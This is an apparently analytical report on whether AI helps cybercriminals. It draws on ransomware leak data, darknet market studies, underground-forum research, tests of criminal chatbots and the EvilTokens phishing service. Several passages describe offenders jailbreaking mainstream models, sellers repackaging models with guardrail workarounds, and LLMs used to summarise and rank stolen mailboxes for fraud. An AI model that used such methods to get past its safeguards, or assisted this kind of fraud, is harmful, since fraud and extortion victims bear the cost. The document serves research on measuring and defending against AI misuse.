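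If AI had halved the payroll of mango's teams, Conti would have saved about $880,000 a year, a small sum compared with its ransoms. AI could matter more by letting a much smaller group run such a service. Check Point Research found nine accounts in a database leaked in May 2026 from The Gentlemen, a newer ransomware service. One person built the ransomware and the affiliates' control panel, ran the infrastructure and managed payouts. The group extracted $190,000 from one victim, after first asking for $250,000. Nine accounts may not be the whole group, and its size is not in itself evidence that AI replaced anyone.

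### LockBit: who registers and who gets a ransom

LockBit's records allow a more direct test of whether a packaged tool is enough. In December 2024, ten months after police first disrupted the group, LockBit opened a "lite" control panel that let almost anyone become an affiliate for $777. Somebody hacked the panel in May 2025 and published its database, which covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025.

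The LockBit panel let affiliates generate a "build," a copy of the ransomware customised for a particular victim. It also gave them a chat site with a prewritten opening message for the victim. Affiliates had to do most of the rest themselves, from breaking in to laundering the money. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found that some affiliates cited victims' own insurance contracts and bank statements when arguing over how much they could pay.

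LockBit kept control of decryption, so affiliates could not unlock a victim's files themselves. The victim paid the affiliate, the affiliate passed on LockBit's 20 percent, and the administrator then supplied the decryption tool. This protected LockBit from affiliates who might keep the whole ransom, but victims and affiliates sometimes waited hours for the administrator to come online. Some victims complained that the tool didn't work.

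*From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues) follows the affiliates in the leaked database from registration to payment. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) gives similar counts from records that British police and their partners had seized earlier.

| Stage | Affiliates up to February 2024 | Affiliates, Dec 2024–Apr 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Registered | 194 | 75 |
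| Created a build | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

Creating a build was easy, and half of the newer affiliates who created one did so within about seven hours of getting an account. But most never received a ransom, so having the packaged tool was not enough to make money. The earlier group did better, but 114 of its 194 members apparently earned nothing after paying thousands of dollars to join.

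Affiliates who earned nothing could still do harm. Nearly half of the newer affiliates, and three fifths of the earlier ones, got far enough to negotiate with a victim, who by then had usually lost access to important files. For assessing uplift, reaching negotiation is probably a better measure of success than payment, and it makes the packaged tool look considerably more dangerous. But it doesn't show how many of these affiliates could have carried out an attack without LockBit.

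The fall from 41 to 13 percent is also hard to interpret. The earlier affiliates had more time to earn a ransom, while some newer ones had only weeks before the records end. The newer affiliates had also joined a cheap, open programme run by a group with a damaged reputation. Gray and colleagues report a steeper fall, from 54 percent to 11.5 percent, but the first figure is the share of affiliates with a build who received a ransom, and the second is the share of attacked victims who paid one.

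They blame a "talent pool bottleneck" because most users created builds but only 156 of 1,183 builds led to a successful attack. That ratio probably exaggerates the failures, since affiliates often made several builds for one victim and some builds were only tests. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* notes that vx-underground, an outside group, generated builds while assessing the panel. The affiliates' results are better evidence that skill or experience mattered.

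According to Castaño and colleagues, LockBit labelled 62 of the 75 users "newbie" and only five "verified." All five verified users appear in Trellix's list of affiliates who received ransoms, compared with five of the other 70. However, LockBit may have verified people after they brought in money, in which case the label would not predict success. Castaño and colleagues also matched at least seven usernames to affiliates from before the police operation, and Trellix found affiliates who had come from a rival service, RansomHub. The open programme was therefore attracting experienced people as well as beginners.

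Trellix attributes 37 of the 103 victims it identified to three affiliates. One of them, known as Christopher, had 14 victims and collected ransoms from 57 percent of them, usually after asking for fairly modest sums and offering a discount. Another attacked 11 victims but received only one ransom, of about $1,500.

Gray and colleagues count 118 victims, of whom 81 discussed a ransom and 18 paid a total of $2.46 million. One payment of about $2.1 million made up 86 percent of the total, and the other 17 averaged roughly $20,000. LockBit and its best affiliates were equally dependent on each other. Without that one payment, LockBit's commissions for more than four months would have been less than one month's pay for mango's teams at Conti. Registration fees could not have made up the difference, since they would have brought in only about $57,000 even if everybody had paid.

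The database covers only the cheap programme, and LockBit's administrator said a separate full panel was still running. Some records are missing, including about one in eight of the expected victim entries, and the researchers could not trace fees in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy. But because the database is full of beginners, it is useful for studying what a packaged tool does for them. They had the ransomware, and by 2025 they could also use a chatbot, yet few received a ransom. The records don't show how many tried AI, and the models of early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026.

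### Cheap access and the work that follows

Affiliates can also buy break-ins cheaply from initial access brokers. Chainalysis estimated that these brokers received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of the roughly $820 million in ransoms it traced for that year (The Record, *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). The security firm Darkweb IQ found that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

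At that price, access costs very little compared with what a successful attack earns. An affiliate might expect a ransom of $20,000, about the average in the LockBit leak without the largest payment, and keep 80 percent. The affiliate would then cover the cost of access if one purchase in 36 led to a ransom, before counting time and other expenses. If getting in were the main difficulty, affiliates would presumably compete for access and drive the price up. The low price suggests that the main difficulty comes later, in taking control of the network and getting the victim to pay.

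Falling prices can also mean that the goods are getting worse. Darkweb IQ describes an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory," which suggests that much of the access on sale is hard to use. An affiliate might find many poor listings for small companies but none for the large company he wants to attack. The average price is weak evidence of what good access costs or how much of it brokers sell privately.

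Chainalysis says that the brokers' $14 million in revenue was about the same as in previous years. If revenue held steady while prices fell by two thirds, brokers must have sold about three times as much access, yet ransom payments stayed roughly flat from 2024 to 2025. This calculation is shaky because the prices and revenue come from different companies and cover slightly different years. Chainalysis also counts only the brokers it has identified, and its total would miss a broker who took a share of the ransom instead of a fee. Even so, the figures fit a market in which more access does not produce much more money.

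Chainalysis warns that AI is helping to industrialise initial access, as are logs from infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords. If so, some of AI's effect may already appear in the price of access. An offender who uses AI to find one more ordinary way into a company saves about $439. AI that could turn poor access into control of a whole network would be worth far more to the affiliate, and to a seller who packaged it.

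### What offenders could buy on darknet markets

Offenders can at least buy access. *Plug and Prey?* examined how much of the rest was on sale at eight anonymous markets, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay, between 2011 and 2017. It started from the choice between making a product and buying it. A standard product is easy to outsource because one seller's version is as good as another's. When a product has to fit one buyer's plans, either side can lose badly if the deal fails, so buyers will more often make it themselves or deal with someone they trust. Anonymous markets, with their escrow and customer reviews, should therefore attract the parts of crime that sellers have standardised.

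The researchers broke common cybercrimes into 13 components, such as malware, hosting and cashing out. They labelled a sample of 1,500 listings by hand and trained software to classify about 44,000 in total. They estimated sales by counting customer reviews, which gives a minimum because many buyers don't leave one.

Sellers offered most of the components, but there was very little trade in many of them. Cash-out products, which included stolen card details and money laundering, brought in about $7.9 million, or 93 percent of the revenue from components sold to other criminals. All the other components together earned about $610,000 in six years, including $58,000 for malware, $18,000 for exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and only $1,200 for hosting. The sample contained no listings for customer support, which someone running an extortion scheme might well want to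 outsource.

Sales were also concentrated, with fewer than 10 percent of vendors (about 174) earning 80 percent of the revenue from these components. Revenue grew over the period, but *Plug and Prey?* concludes that bottlenecks probably remained in outsourcing critical parts of a crime. According to the technology news site Computable, the paper's lead author, Rolf van Wegberg, similarly found in a later doctoral thesis that would-be offenders still faced considerable barriers, partly because not everything was for sale.

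These results weaken the claim that a criminal can buy everything he needs, but the missing parts may have been sold elsewhere. *Plug and Prey?* acknowledges that anonymous markets are poorly suited to subscriptions and affiliate programmes, which excludes most of the business of booters, phishing-as-a-service and ransomware-as-a-service. The data also end in 2017, before LockBit or RaccoonO365 existed. The evidence is strongest for simple, one-off purchases, because a seller with a good standard product had good reason to advertise it.

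Customers spent about $2.6 million on guides and tutorials, more than four times what they spent on all the components other than cash-out combined. Some of these guides may have had nothing to do with cybercrime, and the classifier sometimes confused guides with other products. But if offenders paid that much for explanations, a chatbot that explains things for free could take business from tutorial sellers long before it threatens ransomware sellers.

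## What underground forums show about the use of AI

If chatbots were replacing tutorial sellers, or letting offenders do without sellers altogether, people on underground forums would probably be talking about it. Hughes and colleagues did the largest search for such talk, using CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. The archive spans over 15 years and includes forums on hacking, stolen accounts, video game cheating, spam websites, romance scams and get-rich-quick schemes.

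### How the researchers chose what to read

The team searched for AI terms such as "GPT" and "Claude", and for more ambiguous words such as "model" and "prompt". The search returned 808,526 threads. The team kept the 97,895 that were started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

Two researchers read 3,203 of these discussions closely. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics that software had found in the collection. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

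The random samples were essential. The threads the language model picked were longer and more obviously relevant, but they made coding look like the main use of AI, when other uses were far more common. The model also labelled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but its detailed labels were almost always wrong, so that number can't be used to count the people AI had helped.

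The topic counts are rough too. No AI topic exceeded 100 threads in any month, but the software assigned no topic to 44 percent of the threads on six boards devoted to AI. The study's conclusions therefore rest mostly on what two people read and how they interpreted it.

### Little use of dark AI, and coding help for people who can code

On underground forums, "dark AI" means chatbots that sellers advertise as having no guardrails and, often, special training in crime. Until late 2024, developers advertised new ones on most of the major forums. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which a bot agreed to discuss something illegal. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had learned a skill or built a working tool with one. WormGPT, the best-known brand, always had fewer than 25 threads at a time.

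When one much-publicised product left the market, people who said they had developed it complained about the press coverage. They described the product as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get the same results for free. Interest in dark AI fell from early 2024, and forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

Forum members who already knew how to program got more out of AI, mostly by using ordinary chatbots for ordinary tasks. One had tried ten scripts from the internet for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Much of this coding was for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Other members warned that a user who can't tell which part of a program has broken can't ask the chatbot to fix it. Beginners generally did better with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. The researchers found no credible account of AI discovering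 a new software flaw or meaningfully improving malware.

These findings count against the idea that chatbots were turning novices into capable hackers. They are weaker evidence about sellers' use of AI, because a developer who uses it to maintain a rented service more cheaply has no need to mention it, and the customer may never notice. Hughes and colleagues found no serious criminal tools for sale with a language model inside them, but that doesn't show how many sellers had used one to write their code.

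### Spam, romance fraud and sexualised images

Offenders adopted AI in businesses that earn very little per attempt and were already heavily automated. Some filled websites with AI-written articles to earn money from advertising. Others produced ebooks or ran large numbers of social media bots. A typical scheme might bring in a few hundred dollars a week, and most still required a lot of editing and supervision.

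Romance fraudsters used AI to write messages and produce pictures, and some cloned voices. One forum member described sending victims messages in a cloned voice and occasionally making a deepfake video call. Some used the tools to handle more victims at once, and others to be more convincing to a few.

However, members complained that AI was hurting their trade. Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from spam sites, so the owners made more pages to compensate. Romance fraudsters said potential victims had become more suspicious or were talking to chatbots instead, and some began to advertise that a real person would reply. Anderson and colleagues would call this saturation. AI raised the number of attempts per offender but may have lowered the average harm per attempt, so its effect on total harm is unclear.

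Sexualised images are a clearer case of AI reaching customers through sellers. In 2023 one seller offered fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each, or 90 for $75. The buyer needed no skill, and the service could do serious harm even if it made little money.

The researchers found almost no discussion from before 2026 about using AI agents to run criminal services. Nobody seemed to be selling AI that would set up servers, operate a booter, manage a network of infected computers or cash out stolen money. If dull work like this is the main limit on criminal businesses, AI had barely eased it.

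### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads to study the changes. The extended collection has 175,290 threads, about 77,000 more than the first. If all the added threads were new, the posting rate rose from roughly 2,600 threads a month to 11,000. The archive may also have added older threads, so the real increase could be smaller.

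From January, many members adopted mainstream coding assistants, especially Anthropic's Claude, as legitimate programmers were doing at the same time. They still used the assistants mainly for the general software that an illegal business needs. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of them, and many more complaints were about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain.

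A small trade developed around these tools. Forum members advertised AI skills and asked for help removing the watermarks that AI companies add to images. Scammers pretended to resell access to Claude. *AI in the underground*, a review of forum posts by the security company Sophos, also describes more offers since January to hire or work with AI specialists. Some of these offers came from people who had previously recruited programmers and social engineers.

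Prices for software work fell and freelance jobs became scarce. Some forum members finished projects with AI but couldn't make money from them. Others were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports the same anxiety about work in the posts that Sophos examined.

The direct-help hypothesis predicts falling prices for specialists whose customers can now do the work themselves. But many of these freelancers were doing legitimate work, and a rush of new AI-assisted programmers would also push prices down. The unsold projects fit the marginal-skill hypothesis better, since code that was easy to produce had not given their makers a profitable business. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* raises another possibility, that people who lose IT jobs to AI will turn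 to crime. In that case, AI would increase the number of offenders without helping any of them commit an offence.

Forum members also began to discuss using AI agents for routine administration and maintenance. The study gives few details, but this development is the most likely to overturn its earlier findings.

### Evidence that guardrails add friction

Early on, forum members had some success with jailbreaks. After late 2024 they became frustrated, because new ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. By 2026 the jailbreaks they shared had become more elaborate. Some members switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update the copy on the user's computer. They found that these models were slower, much less capable, and needed a lot of computing power.

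Hughes and colleagues argue that the need for repeated repairs prevents offenders from building large operations, even when individual jailbreaks are easy to find. A business that depends on a jailbreak may have to stop every week to repair it. Their argument is plausible, but the need for repairs also makes a seller's upkeep more valuable.

The researchers also treat the paid market for sexualised images as evidence that guardrails work, since people would have little reason to pay for images a free chatbot would make. They suggest tracking prices over time to measure how well guardrails work. At $1 a picture, though, guardrails added very little to the cost for anyone who knew where to buy. The effort of finding a seller and the risk of being cheated may have been greater deterrents. Both disappear when a popular product drops the restriction, as happened in early 2026 when the chatbot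 Grok let ordinary users of the social network X create sexualised images of real people.

The forum evidence shows that guardrails slow offenders down and push some of them towards worse models. Nobody knows what the frustrated members did next, so the number of crimes the guardrails prevented is unknown.

### Vetted forums and the stages of a fraud

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) looks at some of the closed forums that CrimeBB leaves out. The researchers worked with the security company Flare Systems, whose collection includes forums that vet their members, such as XSS, RAMP and Exploit.in. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163, with 2,264 messages from 21 forums. They excluded sexual images, so their study can't confirm or contradict what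 Hughes and colleagues found on that subject.

Researchers who studied underground forums conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity." The threads they studied named 27 criminal AI products, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or resold jailbreaks. Members regarded Claude as difficult to jailbreak and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as more permissive. One member told others to stop recommending models run at home, which the member called useless for real work. These views agree well with the CrimeBB evidence on guardrails.

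However, the vetted forums showed more signs of a market. A seller on Exploit.in offered an AI system, customised for each buyer, that would phone victims and talk like a real person. On Dread, a dark-web forum, a would-be customer offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up suitable models. These services are close to what Hughes and colleagues looked for and couldn't find.

Trust was a problem here too. An Exploit.in member warned that the seller of one expensive calling tool could secretly collect the passwords his customers stole. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests measuring the share of criminal products that claim to include AI, as a sign of where the market is heading. He expects scammers to profit from AI sooner than malware writers do, partly because individuals have less AI protecting them than companies do.

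Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked at where AI comes up in the course of a fraud. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, from February 2018 to January 2026, and grouped the communities into six stages of fraud.

| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
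| Obtaining card details and other data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Defrauding banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The totals are low partly because of the search terms, which included "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "deepfake" but not "AI" on its own. The search would therefore miss a post that said only that AI had helped with a scam. The differences between stages are more informative than the totals. If people in the bank fraud and laundering communities had mentioned AI as often as those discussing fraud techniques, they would have done so about 30 times instead of eight.

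Members of the laundering community were generally open with one another. They worked through each other's problems in detail, and their posts attracted more replies on average than those at any other stage. This makes their silence about AI more meaningful, but Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether AI was of little use for these tasks, had yet to reach them, or was something members preferred not to discuss.

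### What security companies report

Security companies report more dramatic headline figures. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the anti-ransomware company Halcyon studied 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five specialised markets, and found that posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser described services with free versions, several price levels and automated sales through Telegram, which she took as signs of a sophisticated market.

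An increase this large is hard to dismiss, and it coincides with the surge in AI coding that Hughes and colleagues observed. But 38 posts in a month across 102 channels, forums and markets is a surprisingly low starting point three years after ChatGPT's release. Halcyon may have counted only a narrow type of post, or may have found more posts because its search improved.

*AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. That is more than a fifth of the number of posts on all subjects in the CrimeBB archive. Flashpoint must be counting something very different from what academic researchers count, perhaps including repeated advertisements and automated messages.

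Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) is more restrained, and much of it agrees with the academic studies. The company describes AI as a "productivity layer" that helps criminals write messages, translate, debug code and sort stolen data. It found that most criminal AI services were repackaged versions of existing models. Many were short-lived or deceptive, and unrelated copycats had taken over brand names such as WormGPT.

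Rapid7 disagrees and considers the demand real. It describes a market that ranges from free tools to professional systems costing thousands of dollars, along with deepfake services for passing the identity checks that banks and other companies run on new customers. Stolen accounts on legitimate AI services also sell well, and they give buyers the same mainstream models that Hughes and colleagues found offenders using.

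Rapid7 sells security products, so its doubts about the quality of criminal AI are more persuasive than its claims about demand. The review includes screenshots of advertisements and price lists but doesn't say how many services the company examined, how it chose them or how many customers they had.

### How much the silence proves

How much weight to give the missing trade in AI guides and add-ons, from which Hughes and colleagues argue, depends on how likely such silence would be if AI had brought real gains:

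odds of real gains after silence = odds before × P(silence | real gains) ÷ P(silence | no gains)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there would be a 10 percent chance of seeing no sign of gains if small-time forum sellers were really benefiting from AI, and a 95 percent chance if they were not. Someone who started with even odds and saw no sign should then put the chance of real gains at about 10 percent. If a closed ransomware group could hide its gains 80 percent of the time, seeing no sign would lower the chance only from 50 to about 46 percent.

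If members of open forums were gaining from AI, the forums would probably show it. Spammers and romance fraudsters talked a lot about using AI, so the researchers could detect adoption where it occurred. Sellers also had a strong incentive to boast about AI because it was fashionable, and anyone who could prove that a method worked would have gained customers and status.

Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this was because the methods had matured and worked well. A decline in discussion can therefore mean either success or failure. Their argument is strongest for uses such as running booters, where there was hardly any early excitement.

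The lack of a secondary market also does not settle whether criminals are getting help directly from AI models instead of from sellers. The researchers expected a trade in guides and add-ons because earlier criminal tools were hard to use and had produced one. But the direct-help hypothesis predicts no such trade, because if a general-purpose model is easy enough to use, nobody needs to buy a guide. This had already happened on a small scale. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces in a humanlike way, others told them to use an AI company's own agent, and no market for the bots developed.

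The complaints from beginners make that explanation less likely for hacking as a whole. If mainstream AI had made hacking easy, novices should have reported successes at least occasionally, instead of asking why their code didn't work. The explanation remains reasonable for simpler tasks.

The forums provide much less evidence about organised groups. CrimeBB contains little about fraud against companies, and Hughes and colleagues think that any serious use of deepfakes in such fraud is probably confined to more professional operations. Dupont and colleagues add that members of vetted forums may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some of the people posting are undercover security analysts. Sophos also accepts that some offenders may be experimenting with AI quietly. Conversations are also moving to Telegram, which criminals increasingly use, according to *Cybercrime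 moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026). Flare was already monitoring more than 87,000 criminal channels there in November 2025.

Hughes and colleagues reply that large gains elsewhere should have spread to the forums, which are still big markets. But such spread takes time, and their data can't rule out gains that closed groups made in the first half of 2026 and had not yet shared or sold. New products have also appeared since the data ended. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found one of them, an uncensored AI service called Luciferus, on sale by subscription.

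## AI services sold to offenders

Luciferus is one of many chatbots that sellers have advertised to criminals. Forum members argue about whether these products work, and the surest way to find out is to buy some, as Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) did with the first generation in *Malla*. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and found 14 commercial AI services. They also tested 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public sites where anyone can publish a chatbot. They call all 212 "Mallas", short for "malicious LLM applications" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

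### The criminal chatbots of 2023

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to sell to them. The researchers also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing, so three of their ten purchases failed. An offender whose purchases failed at the same rate would have to spend about 1.4 times the advertised price, on average, for each product received.

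The services were usually somebody else's model under a new name. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT were programs that called older OpenAI models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which cost a few forum tokens, relied on jailbreaks. Three other services hid which model they used, so the researchers trained software to recognise a model from its answers. The researchers then gave all nine services 31 requests based on the sellers' advertisements, sending each one three times.

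| Service | Price | Model behind it | Code that compiled | Readable emails | Web pages that worked |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
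| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (inferred) | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not identified | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not identified | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The results for emails and web pages rest on only five requests each, but price was clearly a poor guide to quality. Evil-GPT, at $10, did better than BadGPT on every measure. The underlying model was also a poor guide. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all seem to have used GPT-3.5, but the share of their code that compiled ranged from 67 percent down to 5. The weaker two often returned no code at all, presumably because the guardrails still worked. If so, these sellers mainly added a way past the guardrails, and most of those workarounds worked poorly.

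The team asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system and ran the 22 that compiled against a copy of it. None succeeded, and most just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. A few of the exploit programs did work on a deliberately vulnerable training platform.

The services also produced poor phishing. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people a mixture of genuine emails, AI-written phishing emails, and phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The participants recognised 78 percent of the AI-written ones as phishing, against 69 percent of the older ones. For phishing websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. The participants also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, so they were probably more alert than usual, and they saw no sender or web addresses. An offender who could already copy an old phishing email would have got no uplift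 from these services and might have done worse.

WormGPT still attracted paying customers. Two of its cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 between July and September 2023, or about $16,000 a month, which is eight times what the booter Asylum Stresser earned but less than vDOS earned. The total came from only 84 payments. The 27 in Bitcoin averaged about $990, far above the advertised price of €109 a month, so a few buyers must have paid for a larger package or a longer subscription. The researchers never received the access they paid for, and forum members made the same complaint, so this revenue is better evidence of demand for criminal AI than of its use.

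The free chatbots may have reached more people. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, nearly three times the average for a sample of the site's popular harmless chatbots. Lin and colleagues treat this as a sign of alarming misuse, but they found suspicious chatbots with software that detects content unsuitable for work, then kept those that would also answer a criminal request. Many users may therefore have wanted sexual role play and never asked for malicious code.

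By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked. Two had lost their websites, and the other three, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models that January. A seller who depends on another company's model can lose the whole product when that company makes a routine upgrade.

The 2023 test results are out of date. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) describes an experiment with 101 participants in which fully automated AI emails got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary control emails got 12 percent. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because this tool also searched for information about each recipient and the experiment measured clicks instead of suspicion. Still, AI phishing emails had gone from worse than the criminals' own to as good as an expert's. AI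 has also become much better at helping people find software flaws, so the failed exploits of 2023 don't show what a seller could offer today.

### EvilTokens and the stolen inbox

Once mainstream chatbots could write convincing emails, sellers had to offer offenders something more. EvilTokens, a phishing-as-a-service business on Telegram, offered to read victims' mail. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes in over 10,000 organisations between its launch in February 2026 and September, when Microsoft seized 50 of its websites under a court order. Police in London arrested two men on suspicion of fraud and money laundering offences and released them on bail.

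EvilTokens broke into mailboxes without AI, by exploiting a sign-in method used by smart TVs and similar devices. This method lets people sign in by typing a short code into a browser on another device. EvilTokens tricked victims into approving the offender's login this way on Microsoft's genuine website, so the offender got in without learning the password. The kit also supplied fake documents and web pages, and kept the stolen access working. Devendorf (2026), in *EvilTokens*, an analysis for the security company Abnormal AI, says it could do so for up to 90 days.

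The service used AI after the emails were stolen. Devendorf found that it used Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to summarise them and pick out account numbers, amounts and payment deadlines. An OpenAI model translated messages for customers who didn't know the victim's language. Cisco Talos' *ARToken*, which draws on earlier research by the security company Sekoia, adds that the system scored each mailbox's financial potential and proposed three ways to use it for fraud. According to Greig, customers could also choose ready-made questions, such as who in the organisation moved the money and who would be best to impersonate.

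| Stage | Ordinary software in the kit | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the victim | 44 email themes, web pages, hosting | Help with tailoring emails, according to Microsoft |
| Getting into the mailbox | The false login request | None reported |
| Keeping access | Automatic renewal | None reported |
| Finding an opportunity | Keyword alerts, lists of staff | Summaries, translation, ranking of targets |
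| Carrying out the fraud | Sending email from the victim's account | Suggested frauds and draft messages |

The sources disagree about the first stage. Devendorf wrote in April that AI was not writing the phishing emails, while Microsoft's later account includes an AI assistant for writing them. The service may have added the assistant in between. Morag (2026), in *What is EvilTokens?*, an analysis for the security company Flare, warns that EvilTokens was changing quickly and that only its operators had claimed some of the newer functions existed.

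Some of what looks like AI was ordinary software. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) credits the AI feature with finding the victims in finance and executive jobs. But according to Devendorf, the kit found them by downloading the organisation's staff directory, and it spotted phrases such as "wire transfer" with a keyword search. A customer without the AI would still have had a mailbox, a staff list and payment alerts.

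The models were ordinary. Anyone can download Llama, and OpenAI sold GPT-4o-mini, the cheap model used for translation, to the public. The seller added a connection between the models and the stolen mail, a set of useful questions, and the tutorials and support that Morag describes. A customer could have copied the emails into a chatbot himself, but he would have had to know what to look for. The seller hypothesis predicts this kind of packaging.

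EvilTokens did not need a jailbreak for its most useful functions, such as summarising and translating email from stolen mailboxes. Office workers ask AI to do the same tasks all day, and a model's guardrails cannot easily detect that a mailbox is stolen. A request to identify the best person to impersonate is easier to refuse, but a seller can send it to an open-weight model.

#### Who paid, and what they got

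*Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the operators collected about $1.1 million from more than 700 cryptocurrency addresses between October 2025 and June 2026, or roughly $120,000 a month. That is seven or eight times WormGPT's income. The average address paid about $1,570, which is less than the joining fee plus one month's subscription, so many customers must have bought something cheaper or paid from several addresses. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that traced the money with Microsoft, gave the price as $100 to $300 a month, and Cisco Talos mentions a separate $500 lifetime purchase, a program for browsing victims' accounts. The payments also begin four months before the launch date usually given, so they may include sales of an earlier product.

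With those doubts in mind, the figures can be set beside those for RaccoonO365, which had no AI of this kind:

| | RaccoonO365 | EvilTokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known revenue | at least $100,000 | about $1.1 million |
| Known compromised accounts | just over 5,000 | more than 12,000 |
| Accounts per paying customer | 25 to 50 | about 17 |
| Revenue per account | about $20 | about $92 |

One customer figure is an estimate and the other is a count of payment addresses, and some break-ins surely went unnoticed. Even so, there is no sign that EvilTokens customers each broke into more accounts. They paid more than four times as much per account, which suggests that they expected to earn more from each one. Of the three parts of total harm, AI probably increased the average harm per attack more than the number of attacks.

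The higher price could equally reflect the break-in method, which defeated login codes and could survive a change of password. Because the seller offered the AI and the break-in tools together, the revenue cannot show how much customers would have paid for either alone. Reports of the takedown give the number of compromised inboxes but not the total money stolen, so the frauds that followed can't be used to determine whether the AI explains the higher price.

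Microsoft says that offenders used to need days or weeks to go through a breached inbox and that EvilTokens took minutes. Devendorf says they used to need only hours. If each inbox used to take one day, the AI saved a customer with 17 inboxes about 17 days of reading, which is a real help but hardly a new capability. Speed may have mattered more than the labour saved, because an offender who needs a week to find an unpaid invoice may be noticed and lose access before he can act on it.

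EvilTokens made it easier for customers to work out how to make money from a compromised mailbox, a step where many customers of earlier services may have got stuck. A Coinbase investigator told Roberts that the kit "completely obliterates the barrier to entry" for phishing. That seems too strong, because RaccoonO365 and other services had already made the break-in easy, and $1,500 is a lot for a beginner. Customers also still needed somewhere to send the money, and nothing in the accounts of the AI suggests that it recruited money mules or moved the proceeds.

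Other sellers offer similar features. Atos' *From Prompt to Phish* describes a phishing toolset with an AI component called Shikamaru that analyses stolen emails, maps relationships and ranks targets. Eye Security, another security company, found a kit that uses AI to map an organisation's invoices and outstanding balances. Cisco Talos examined a control panel called ARToken that shares so much with EvilTokens that the two are probably parts of one business. Eye Security's kit may be related as well. There could therefore be fewer independent sellers with this feature than reports about it.

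### Outsider Enterprise and the label "AI-powered"

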